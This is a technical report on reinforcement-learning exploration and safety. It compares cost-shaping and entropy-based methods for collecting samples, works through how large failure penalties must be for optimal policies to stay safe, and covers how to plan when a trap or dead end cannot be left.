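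Rescaling and clipping also fail in opposite ways. With rescaling, the most-visited room always costs 5, even if it is ahead by only one visit, so the robot may make long detours to correct a trivial difference. With N(s)/b(s) and clipping, once the robot has visited each room 50 times, every room costs 5 and the planner goes back to choosing the shortest route. A ceiling high enough to prevent this also raises the factor c̄ in the bound on the number of steps.

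Tarbouriech and colleagues leave open whether the costs provably reduce the number of steps GOSPRL needs, and how much they even out visits. Their only cost-shaping experiment is the one with the trap state, whose cost stayed at 10 throughout.

They also describe a way to make sampling more even over time without changing any costs. The planner can take only the least-visited state as its goal, rather than all under-sampled states, so the agent doesn't work through one neighbourhood before seeing the next. The bound on the number of steps stays the same, but they expect a single goal to be slower in practice.

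### Rewards for rare states

A larger body of work turns the sign around and gives rare states a reward instead of giving common ones a cost. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, looked for a policy that maximises the entropy of the visits,

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s),

which is largest when the agent spends the same share of its time in every state. When all the requirements b(s) are equal, maximising H is the same as minimising the KL divergence L₂.

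Their algorithm repeats four steps. It estimates how much time the current behaviour spends in each state, sets the reward of each state to the gradient of the entropy there, finds a policy that does well on this reward, and adds that policy to a growing mixture. To act, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it. In the four rooms, the reward −(log d(s) + 1) would be 2.00 for the study, 0.61 for the pantry, 0.39 for the kitchen and −0.31 for the hall. (The actual algorithm adds a small constant inside the logarithm, since the reward of an unvisited state would otherwise be infinite.)

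Hazan and colleagues proved that the mixture can get arbitrarily close to the highest entropy any policy can achieve. For 100 states and a gap of 0.02, their formula gives about 770 million rounds of planning. The method needed far fewer in preliminary experiments with two simple control tasks and a simulated four-legged robot, where the agent learned to get to the reachable states within a small number of rounds. As the mixture grew, the robot also visited more distinct places in the same amount of time.

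This proves the Frank-Wolfe argument behind Claim 1 in a related setting, where the agent maximises entropy and has no goal to reach. That agent can spend all its time balancing its visits, while a GOSPRL agent has to balance them on its way to a goal.

In *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung (2019) showed that when an agent is never reset, a fixed policy is generally not the best one for objectives of this kind. Suppose the agent should divide its time equally between two rooms and spend as little as possible in the long corridor between them. A fixed policy leaves a room with the same probability at every step, so it uses the corridor at a constant rate. An agent that changes its policy can stay longer in each room and cross less often. Cheung's algorithm delays its gradient updates to control these policy changes. Claim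 1 includes a simple version of this delay, because the costs stay fixed until the trip ends.

Count-based bonuses are a simpler form of the same idea. The agent receives a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an action in a given state, often in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried action a in state s. With a scaling constant of 1, the bonus is 0.5 after four tries and 0.16 after 40. The designer doesn't need to define "even" by choosing a target distribution, but the agent may collect many samples the designer didn't ask for.

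### Even visits and enough visits

An agent can spread its visits almost evenly across states and still miss one that it needs to sample. With 100 states, the maximum entropy is log 100, or about 4.605. If the agent divides its time equally among 99 of them and never enters the last one, the entropy is log 99, or about 4.595. This is only about 0.01 below the maximum, but the search has failed if the unvisited state contains the reward.

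Tarbouriech and colleagues make the general version of this argument. Entropy is a sum with one term for each state and action, and a guarantee on the sum implies nothing about any single term. They therefore considered replacing it with the smallest share that any state and action receives, which Cheung's second algorithm can maximise. This does guarantee at least one visit everywhere, but the proven time is at least of the order of

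min{ D²S²A/ω², D³/ω³ },

where ω is the largest value that the smallest share can have, and is never more than 1/(SA). For the nine-cell robot this comes to more than 5.8 million steps even if ω is as large as possible. GOSPRL's bound for the same task is about 3,600, and both figures ignore hidden constants. They compare what each proof guarantees, and the actual running times may be much closer.

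The experiments tested the same point. In the chain, the corridor and the four-room floor, each algorithm had to collect ten samples of every action in every state, this time without knowing the transition probabilities. Tarbouriech and colleagues compared GOSPRL with four alternatives:

- MaxEnt, Cheung's algorithm for maximising entropy over states and actions.
- 0-UCRL, a count-based method that rewards an action less the further its visits exceed the requirement.
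- 0/1-UCRL, which gives a reward of 1 for under-sampled actions and 0 for all others.
- A policy that chooses its actions at random.

The two UCRL methods use an optimistic algorithm designed to earn a high average reward. Over 30 runs in each world, GOSPRL consistently collected all the samples and did so faster than 0/1-UCRL. The other three methods struggled to finish. GOSPRL also beat 0/1-UCRL on randomly generated MDPs where each action needed between 0 and 100 samples, and its times varied less between runs.

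When the algorithms needed only one sample of each action, they performed about equally well. All except the random policy are optimistic, so they behave similarly while they have almost no data. Their performance differed when some actions had enough samples and others did not.

These results show that algorithms built to spread visits are slow to collect a fixed number of samples from every state. They don't show which algorithm spread its visits most evenly, because the experiments measured only how many states had met their sample requirements at each moment. They also don't count against Claim 1, because a GOSPRL agent with visit-based costs would still treat every under-sampled state as a goal and so keep the guarantee that MaxEnt lacks.

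One experiment aimed to estimate the transition probabilities accurately, which is closer to the purpose of an even distribution. It compared GOSPRL, which tightened its requirements in stages, with Weighted MaxEnt, a version of entropy maximisation that gives more weight to noisy actions. GOSPRL did better in all three test worlds. Its requirements accounted for where more data was useful, and the agent didn't have to balance its visits beyond that.

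### Active coverage

The closest thing to a proof that visit-dependent signals can speed up sampling comes from Al-Marjani and colleagues. Their algorithm CovGame, for agents that keep returning to a fixed start, treats sampling as a game between a learner, which chooses a policy, and an adversary, which places rewards on the states and actions that the learner has neglected. After each episode, the adversary sets the reward of each action in proportion to

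exp(−ξ n),

where n is its number of visits since the adversary last started afresh and ξ is a rate that the algorithm adjusts.

With ξ = 0.1 in the four rooms, the study would receive 65% of the total reward, the pantry 20%, the kitchen 13% and the hall 2%. GOSPRL's rule in the same form would give everything to the study and nothing to the others. A CovGame agent on its way to the study therefore has a reason to prefer the kitchen and pantry to the hall, as Claim 1 intends. (The real algorithm counts visits separately for each step of the episode, which this example leaves out.)

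When states need very different numbers of samples, CovGame drops those with small requirements once it has covered them and resets the rewards for the rest. Otherwise, a state that needs ten samples would draw exploration away from one that needs a thousand.

The proof shows that the number of episodes is at most 64 times the theoretical minimum when all requirements are equal, plus a term for learning the map. One part of that term contains a constant of 65,536. The guarantee is therefore informative for very large sampling tasks but of little use for a floor with nine cells. Al-Marjani and colleagues present no experiments that would show how the algorithm behaves there.

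Since every episode has the same length, using the fewest episodes also minimises total over-sampling. But the result doesn't settle the question about GOSPRL, because a CovGame agent is reset to the start after each episode and never has to cross the hall to get back. It also maximises a reward over a fixed number of steps, which avoids the problem of trips that grow longer.

Al-Marjani and colleagues also give a reason not to aim for even visits. If the agent must later find a good policy for any reward, a state it can hardly reach matters little, because no policy will collect much reward there. They therefore set each state's sample target in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. If that probability is 1% for some cell, collecting 1,000 samples there takes about 100,000 episodes, while the proportional rule requires 10 samples and about 1,000 episodes.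 This reasoning depends on episodes having limited length. An agent that is never reset may need an accurate estimate of a remote state, because the route to its goal could lead through that state.

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) reduces the computation needed for maximum-entropy exploration. Its algorithm, EVE, finds a high-entropy policy from eigenvectors, without repeatedly running each policy to see which states it visits. In gridworlds where moves never fail, EVE explored about as well as methods that need those runs. Its objective is based on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so the objection about the missing hundredth state applies to it too.

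### When the two costs work against each other

Any method that favours rarely visited states also draws the agent towards traps. A trap that the agent avoids is one of the least-visited states, so maximum-entropy exploration or a count-based bonus makes it one of the most rewarding to visit.

Visit-based costs don't reward the trap directly. If the designer sets its sampling requirement to zero, its target share is also zero. The squared-error gradient of an unvisited trap is then 0, the same as for a state exactly on target, so this rule alone does not specially discourage visits to it. The KL gradient is undefined because it involves the logarithm of zero. The designer therefore has to give the trap a fixed cost and apply the visit-based costs only to the other states.

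The two costs can still conflict. Tarbouriech and colleagues discuss them separately, and the calculation below is inferred from the detour example, not a published result. With a trap cost of 10, the direct route (three ordinary steps and the trap) has a total cost of 13 and the nine-step detour has a total cost of 9, so the agent takes the detour. Repeated visits raise the visit-based costs along the detour. Once they average more than 13/9, or about 1.44 per step, the direct route has the lower total cost.

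The effect can be large. Suppose every ordinary step costs N(s,a)/b(s,a), up to a ceiling of 10, and each of these actions starts with exactly the ten samples it needs. The goal needs 100 more samples, the agent returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, and moves never fail. The agent takes the detour five times, which raises the detour's cost to 13.5, and then goes through the trap. From then on it takes about three trips through the trap for every detour, because a trip through the trap raises the cost of only three ordinary steps, while a detour raises the cost of nine. After 100 trips it has visited the trap 71 times, whereas it would never have gone there without the visit-based costs.

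One remedy is to give the two kinds of cost separate ceilings. If visit-based costs can't exceed v, the detour costs at most 9v and the direct route costs at least 3 plus the trap's cost, so the agent will always prefer the detour if the trap costs more than 9v − 3. If the agent has already slipped one step along the direct route, turning back costs at most 10v and carrying on costs at least 2 plus the trap's cost, so the trap has to cost more than 10v − 2 for the agent to always turn back.

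| Ceiling on visit-based costs (v) | Trap cost needed at the start | Trap cost needed after a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no visit-based costs) | 6 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 42 | 48 |

Both ways of meeting these conditions have drawbacks. A low v limits how much the agent can even out its visits, since with v = 1.4 it will never accept a route that is more than 40% longer. A high trap cost raises c̄, which raises the bound on the number of steps. The designer also needs to know the length of the detour, which may be what the agent is exploring to find out. A separate constraint limiting trap visits would keep the two aims apart without this calculation.

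If the detour's length is unknown, a cautious designer can start with v = 1, let the agent learn the map around the trap, and add visit-based costs only when the planner can check that a safe route still has a lower cost than one through the trap.

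## How large must the penalty on a dangerous state be?

After an agent has collected its samples, its behaviour depends on the task's own rewards. In these, the designer has to choose the penalty for dangerous states, such as the −5 for each step in the puddle. If the penalty is too small, the best policy passes through the dangerous states, and an agent that learns the task perfectly will follow it.

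A penalty may have to be much larger than the cost that diverted the agent in the detour example, because the harm can come long after the action that made it certain, and the discount factor γ shrinks whatever comes late. The harm may also be only a possibility. If a dangerous policy can earn at most G more than a safe one, and leads to failure with probability q after T steps, the agent values a penalty P at only qγ^T·P when it makes its choice. The safe policy is then better if

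P > G / (qγ^T).

This is simple arithmetic, not a published theorem. The theorems below have roughly the same form but differ in what they assume about G, q and T.

### Failures that come late

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) studies environments where an action always has the same outcome, so q is 1. The designer gives the agent a list of failure states, such as a robot lying on the ground. Irrecoverable states, like that of the car 15 metres from the barrier, are not on the list, because the designer would need to know the environment's dynamics to find them. Thomas and colleagues assume only that an agent in an irrecoverable state will fail soon, within H* steps, whatever it does.

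They then change the task so that an agent that fails stays in the failure state and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards in the original task. If

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^{H*} − r_max,

then every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one.

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever, which is worth

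[r_max(1 − γ^{H*}) − Cγ^{H*}] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, so it gets at least r_min at every step and a discounted return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the value of an unsafe action to be lower than this bound and solving for C gives the condition.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.7 if H* is 100 and 151 if H* is 500. The agent incurs C at every step from failure onwards, so the total penalty, discounted to the moment of failure, is C/(1 − γ), or 100C. The highest possible discounted return is 100, so with H* = 500 the total penalty must exceed about 151 times the most the agent could ever earn.

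The required penalty can rise with the number of decisions per second, even when the danger stays the same. Suppose the car's top speed is 20 metres per second. Once a crash is unavoidable, braking as hard as possible can delay it by at most 2.5 seconds. If the car makes ten decisions per second, H* is 25 and C must exceed 0.29. If it makes a hundred decisions per second and the designer leaves γ at 0.99, H* is 250 and C must exceed 11.3. The penalty must be larger because the agent now discounts an event one second away by 63% instead of 10%.

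### Testing the penalty on simulated robots

An agent can compute these values only if it knows where its actions lead. Thomas and colleagues extend the proof to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided that the set always contains the true one. The planner assumes the worst state in the set, whereas GOSPRL plans optimistically. If some action still appears to be worth at least as much as earning r_min forever under this assumption, the planner's choice is safe. Far from the agent's data, the sets are likely to be so large that no action meets this condition, so the theorem provides no guarantee there.

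The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), departs from the theory in several ways. It trains a group of neural networks to predict what happens next and improves its policy on simulated ten-step runs, starting from states the agent has visited. It averages over the networks' predictions because planning for the worst one was too conservative and hindered exploration. After each episode, it recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far, using its ten-step planning horizon in place of the unknown H*. If a robot's fall can become unavoidable more than ten steps before it happens, this C may be too small.

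Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward:

- Hopper, which has one leg and must not fall over.
- Cheetah-no-flip, whose head must not touch the ground.
- Ant, which has four legs and must not fall over.
- Humanoid, which has two legs and must not fall over.

In the experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a failure ended the episode. They removed the standard bonus for staying upright from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid because it partly serves the same purpose as the penalty.

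Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four methods that learn without a model of the environment. In Recovery RL, a separate policy takes over when a learned estimate of the danger is too high. The other three (Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL and RCPO) limit or penalise the estimated risk. Over five runs of each method, SMBPO achieved similar or higher returns with a fraction of the violations. They plotted these results as return against accumulated violations.

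Part of this advantage may come from having a model, since an agent that can predict falls needs to experience fewer of them. The comparison with MBPO is a better test of the penalty, because MBPO is the same algorithm with C = 0. It learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more violations. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand instead of using the formula, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

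### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when a penalty for failure, without an explicit rule against it, leads an agent to learn exactly the policy that earns the most reward among those that never fail.

Their answer relies on the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. At 20 metres per second, the car is in the kernel when it is 30 metres from the barrier and outside it at 15 metres. A system in the kernel can stay there indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails after a finite time.

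Massiani and colleagues also assume that actions have fixed outcomes and that, from any state outside the kernel, failure occurs within a fixed time T_f. They apply the penalty once, at the moment of failure. They prove that with any penalty above some finite threshold P*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

The same proof shows why a larger penalty does no harm in theory. Inside the kernel, the best policy never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and the value of a state there doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Raising the penalty from a thousand to a million lowers only the values of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

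When time runs in steps, the threshold is

P* = [ R_U(1 − γ^{T_f+1})/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low ] / γ^{T_f}.

R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_in is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the agent in the kernel, and R_out is the highest reward for any other action. V_low is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the worst case is R_U = R_out = 1 and R_in = V_low = 0. The table compares the resulting one-off penalty with Thomas and colleagues' penalty.

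| Longest time to failure | Penalty per step, C | Total of C from failure on | One-off penalty, P* | One-off penalty if the agent can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 112 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 | 177 | 276 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,120 | 15,270 | 15,370 |

The two theorems nearly agree once the penalties are in the same units, and the remaining differences come from different ways of counting steps. The last column is for dangers the agent can leave, like the puddle. Massiani and colleagues say that the theorem still holds there with a higher threshold, but leave the calculation to the reader. The figures come from assuming that the agent earns the highest reward forever, before and after it fails. Whether the agent can continue after failing matters most when failure comes quickly, because an agent that fails and stops also loses its future rewards, which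 already discourages it from failing.

### Why the smallest penalty is hard to find

The formula requires a designer to know almost everything about the problem in advance. T_f and the three reward terms depend on the boundary of the viability kernel, which takes an accurate model and often a great deal of computation to find. V_low is the value of the best safe policy in its worst state, so the designer would have to solve the task before calculating the penalty. Even then, the formula generally gives a penalty that is large enough but may be much larger than necessary.

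In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the formula is exact. A robot on a shelf receives −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. The shelf has length 1, the robot's speed is 0.2, and the agent's time horizon, τ, is 1 (events τ units away count for about 37% of their full value). The penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 39 if it takes 3, and 295 if it takes 5.

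Lengthening the horizon lowers the threshold only up to a point, because the agent gives more weight to both the crash and the unpleasant drive along the shelf. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is 59 for τ = 0.2, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 5.0 for τ = 5.

Their second example is a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. It has a weak thruster, makes one decision per second and uses γ = 0.6. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest safe penalty, to the nearest whole number, for different rewards:

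| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for being at rest in the target orbit, 0 otherwise | any penalty above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target orbit, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, and a further charge for using the thruster | 136 |

In the second case, a satellite that flies through the target orbit too fast to stop still collects the reward on its way to failure. With γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 that arrives nine seconds later is discounted to about 1.1, hardly more than a single reward. In the third case, some safe states have low values because the satellite must slow down or burn fuel there, so failing soon can look better than a long recovery. The satellite and its dangers are the same in all three cases, so the right penalty depends on the task as well as the environment.

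### When failure is only likely

The results so far hold only when each action has a fixed outcome. On a slippery floor, a robot next to a puddle always has some chance of sliding into it, so the designer has to decide which risks are acceptable.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix, without experiments. The designer chooses a limit α, and an action counts as safe if some later policy keeps the probability of ever failing below α. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. One of their conditions on the penalty is then

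C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − α)r_min] / (qγ^H − α).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a limit of 5%, the penalty C must exceed 1.4 if dangerous actions fail at least half the time. It must exceed 22 if they fail at least 10% of the time, and 222 if they fail at least 6% of the time.

The denominator shows that no penalty satisfies the condition unless qγ^H exceeds α. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can never exceed α, which would rule out every case, but this holds only if some action's risk lies exactly at the limit. The formula is useful when the actions' risks are either comfortably below 5% or well above it.

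Overman and Bayati (2025) assume this gap explicitly in *The Oversight Game*. In their model, an AI agent decides at each step whether to act alone or ask for help, while a human decides whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the agent's action or shut it down. Asking and overseeing each have a cost, and an unsafe action incurs a penalty λ. Their margin condition requires that every pair of policies that isn't perfectly safe leads to a violation with probability at least η.

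Under this condition, every best pair of policies is safe if

λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / [(1 − γ)η].

At worst, a safe pair of policies incurs both costs at every step forever. An unsafe pair has an expected loss of at least ηλ. If the two costs add up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost of constant oversight is 100, so with η = 0.01 the penalty λ must exceed 10,000. Halving η doubles this threshold.

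The proof has two gaps. First, it counts the penalty for a violation in full however late the violation happens, although the agent discounts it. If the violation comes after 500 steps, the same argument needs a penalty of about 1.5 million. Second, the margin condition fails for most randomised policies, since a policy that takes an unsafe action once in a million tries is unsafe but has a tiny violation probability. The second gap is easier to close, because a single team with a discounted reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. A finite environment has only finitely many such policies, so the smallest violation probability among the unsafe ones is above zero.

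Overman and Bayati also trained such a pair in a gridworld with lava, where asking and overseeing were each penalised by 0.1 and a violation by 50. If we ignore a small charge for every step, the theorem covers this penalty only if every unsafe pair causes a violation at least 40% of the time. Some unsafe pairs probably fail less often, because the human's corrections were random safe moves. Violations still fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, measured in batches of 50 test runs. A penalty far below the guaranteed level can therefore be enough in practice.

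### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task's rewards. The safest policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, but that probability may not be zero. Their tasks have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state.

They call their answer the Minmax penalty. Its size is

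P = (R_max − R_min) × T_max / κ,

and if the lowest ordinary reward is already below −P, an unsafe state receives that reward instead. T_max is the expected number of steps until the task ends, from the worst state and under the slowest policy that is certain to end it. (Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this the diameter, but the diameter D used earlier depends on the fastest policy.)

The number κ, called controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. This definition makes sense only for pairs that differ in safety, because otherwise κ would be zero whenever two policies are equally safe. With this restriction, κ is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

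The proof uses the same comparison of gain and risk. A riskier policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) × T_max more reward before the task ends, but in some state it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least κ. If κP exceeds that maximum gain, the riskier policy can't be optimal.

The theorem also states that with any smaller penalty, the best policy is unsafe for every set of task rewards. The paper's four-state example contradicts this. An agent loses 1 unit of reward per step and can head for an adjacent unsafe state or for a middle state one step from the goal. If moves never fail, the agent loses 2 on the way to the goal, so it prefers the unsafe state unless the penalty there exceeds 2. The Minmax penalty is also 2, and in this case it is the smallest that works.

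Now suppose each move goes wrong with probability 0.4. At the start, a wrong move takes the agent to the state it didn't choose, and in the middle state it leaves the agent where it is. T_max is still 2, but κ falls to 0.2, so the Minmax penalty is 10. Going through the middle state takes 1 step plus an average of 1.67 more to reach the goal. The agent's first choice only changes the odds of taking this path or entering the unsafe state, so the safer choice is better once the penalty exceeds 2.67, and a penalty of 3 would be enough.

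Nangue Tasse and colleagues similarly report that a smaller penalty based on κ alone produced safe policies when the chance of a wrong move was close to one half. The Minmax penalty is thus sufficient, but only sometimes the smallest that works.

### Learning the penalty during training

An agent can't measure κ and T_max directly, because that would mean trying every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have it track the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, V_max and V_min, and use the difference as the penalty. If the highest estimate is 1 and the lowest is −3, the penalty for entering an unsafe state is 4. The agent updates the penalty as its estimates change.

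This rule leaves out κ, but the penalty still grows in noisy environments, because accidents lower V_min. Suppose V_max is 1 and, in some state, the agent fails half the time whatever it does and otherwise gets no reward. Once the agent has learned this, the state's value is about −P/2. The new penalty is 1 + P/2, which settles at 2 after repeated updates. If the agent fails 90% of the time, the penalty settles at 10. In an irrecoverable state, the value is −P, and each round of updates adds another 1 to the penalty, without limit, for as long as the agent keeps visiting the state. Because V_max never falls and V_min never rises, a single extreme estimate by a neural network can also inflate the penalty for the rest of training. These problems follow from the update rule, but experiments are needed to show how often they matter in practice.

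Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a small gridworld with lava next to the start. A random move replaced the agent's chosen one with probability 0.25. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. They compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the moves less reliable.

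A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals on a plane, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The comparison algorithms were TRPO, a standard method that ignores safety apart from the rewards, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which also try to keep the expected number of collisions at zero. Over ten runs, all three earned high returns but kept colliding relatively often. TRPO with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions and somewhat lower returns. Since plain TRPO already had a fixed penalty of 1, this comparison directly shows that the size of the penalty mattered. The results are again plotted as curves, which show the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

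In a simpler task with one large pillar to avoid, the amount of noise made little difference to failures or returns over five runs. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a poster about the same method, reports that the agent learns a shorter or longer safe route depending on the noise.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) return to the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. They stress that the rule works with any base algorithm and has no settings to tune, and they again report safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

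### Why a very large penalty can still do harm

In theory, any penalty above the threshold of Massiani and colleagues gives the same best policy. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues and of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, larger penalties slowed learning. Both findings can hold because the theorem is about the best policy once the agent knows all the values exactly, not how long the agent takes to learn them.

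Suppose a robot can stay where it is and earn 0, or make a move that earns 1 but ends in failure once in 10,000 tries. With a penalty of 1,000 for failure, the move is still worth about 0.9 on average. But suppose the robot fails on its first try. If it moves its estimate of the move's value a tenth of the way toward each result, as the agent in the lava gridworld did, the estimate drops from 0 to −100. It then takes 44 successful moves to bring the estimate above 0, compared with 7 if the penalty were 10.

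Meanwhile, the robot mostly stays where it is, although moving is the better policy. It makes the move only when it explores, perhaps once in 40 decisions if it picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time. Recovering from the failure would then take about 1,760 decisions with the larger penalty and 280 with the smaller one.

In a noisy environment, a large penalty can make standing still the best policy. If each trip a robot makes earns 1 and has an unavoidable 1% chance of failure, a failure penalty above 100 makes every trip a loss on average. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues doesn't apply here, because no state is perfectly safe once the robot starts moving. They expect penalties to reduce performance in such cases and suggest setting a limit on risk instead. Nangue Tasse and colleagues exclude the problem by comparing only policies that eventually end the task.

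Large penalties also make value estimates noisier. If an action fails 1% of the time, the standard deviation of its outcome is about a tenth of the penalty. To estimate the action's average value to within about 0.1, an agent needs roughly 100 tries with a penalty of 10 and a million with a penalty of 1,000. Raising the penalty tenfold therefore requires a hundred times the data, but the agent must also learn the differences between safe routes, and these stay as small as before.

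Neural networks add a further problem because they can smooth the sudden drop in value at the edge of the viability kernel, which grows with the penalty. This smoothing gives nearby safe states too low a value, so the agent may avoid them. Massiani and colleagues note that their analysis breaks down for such approximations, because the values inside and outside the kernel are no longer independent. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and recommend the smallest sufficient penalty.

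The experiments directly show slower learning, but none measured how often agents stop moving or how unstable their value estimates become. In this report, the evidence for those two effects is the arithmetic above.

### Making a smaller penalty sufficient

Instead of raising the penalty, a designer can often lower the threshold, usually most effectively by penalising an earlier event. If a robot takes 100 steps to hit the ground after losing its balance, penalising the impact requires a total penalty of 173, as the earlier table shows. If the designer counts a large tilt as the failure and the robot reaches it within 10 steps, 10.6 is enough. The tilt has to be a reliable sign of a fall, or the agent will also avoid positions from which it could have recovered.

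Removing rewards that the agent can collect on its way to failure also helps. Rewarding the satellite only for stopping in the target orbit, rather than for passing through it, cut the required penalty from 111 to almost zero. But the agent then rarely receives rewards, so it gets less guidance while it learns.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the total penalty needed for a failure 500 steps away from about 15,120 to 649. But the agent then has to predict rewards much further ahead, and as the shelf example showed, a longer horizon can raise the penalty needed if staying safe earns negative reward.

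If the threshold is unknown, an algorithm can start with a small penalty and raise it while failures continue, as methods with adaptive multipliers do. This avoids an excessive penalty at the start, but the agent will fail more often while the penalty is too low.

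## What happens when a trap cannot be left?

Raising a penalty while failures continue works only if the agent survives them. If the middle cell of the bottom row is an open stairwell instead of a puddle, the robot's first failure ends its exploration.

If a robot that falls into the stairwell cannot leave, the floor is no longer communicating and its diameter D is infinite, so the GOSPRL guarantee doesn't apply. The expected cost of a trip is also infinite for any policy with some chance of falling in, even 5%, because each step costs at least 1 and a robot in the stairwell never arrives.

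For a planner that knows the map, this infinite cost rules out every route past an unguarded stairwell as long as a safe route exists, without any cost-shaping. But a GOSPRL agent plans optimistically, so its cost estimate is never infinite. Suppose the robot has fallen down the stairwell, has one goal left, and has tried each of the four actions 1,000 times without getting out. Tarbouriech and colleagues' formula, with a 10% chance of error, still gives an estimate of about 12 steps to the goal. GOSPRL keeps ending the attempt, updating the plan and trying again from the same place.

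### A charge for giving up

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows how to plan when the model is known but some risk of a dead end may be unavoidable. If every policy has an infinite expected cost, the planner can't use expected cost to tell good policies from bad ones, so the paper proposes two other ways to compare them.

One approach is to assign a finite penalty to failure. In one example, a traveller has a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular flight is much cheaper but has a connection that the traveller might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight can be the better choice.

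The obvious rule is to charge an amount K whenever the agent enters a dead end. (Kolobov and colleagues call this amount D, which here already stands for the diameter.) This rule has an odd consequence. Suppose K is 100 and a state has a single action, which costs 1.01 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time and to the goal otherwise. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so a state with some hope left costs more than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere, and cap the cost of every state at K:

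v(s) = min{ K, min over a of [ c(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] }.

This is the same as adding an action that costs K and ends the journey. The result is again an ordinary shortest path problem, which the usual algorithms solve.

Suppose a robot can take a short route of 4 steps with a 5% chance of a dead end, or a safe route of 10 steps. A failed trip adds a charge K to the steps already taken. If the danger lies on the last step, every trip by the short route takes 4 steps, so its expected cost is 4 + 0.05K and the safe route is better once K exceeds 120. If the danger lies on the first step, a failed trip takes only 1 step, so the expected cost is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (1 + K) and the threshold rises to 123.

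| Charge for giving up (K) | Short route, danger on last step | Safe route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 10 | give up at the start |
| 50 | 6.5 | 10 | short route |
| 120 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 500 | 29 | 10 | safe route |

The penalty has to cover everything the agent loses by getting stuck. A GOSPRL agent that needs 40 samples from one place makes about 40 trips. If it takes the short route each time, it has a 13% chance of completing them all. A penalty based on the value of one sample would be far too low for the first trip, because an agent that gets stuck then also loses the other 39 samples.

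The other approach treats failure as infinitely bad, as it would be for climbers on Mount Everest. The planner first finds the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state and keeps only the actions that achieve it. Among the remaining policies, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost on successful trips. In the example, it takes the safe route, and would do so even if that route had 10,000 steps. It would also choose a 10,000-step route to reduce the risk of failure from 5% to 4.9%, and few designers would want a robot vacuum cleaner to do that.

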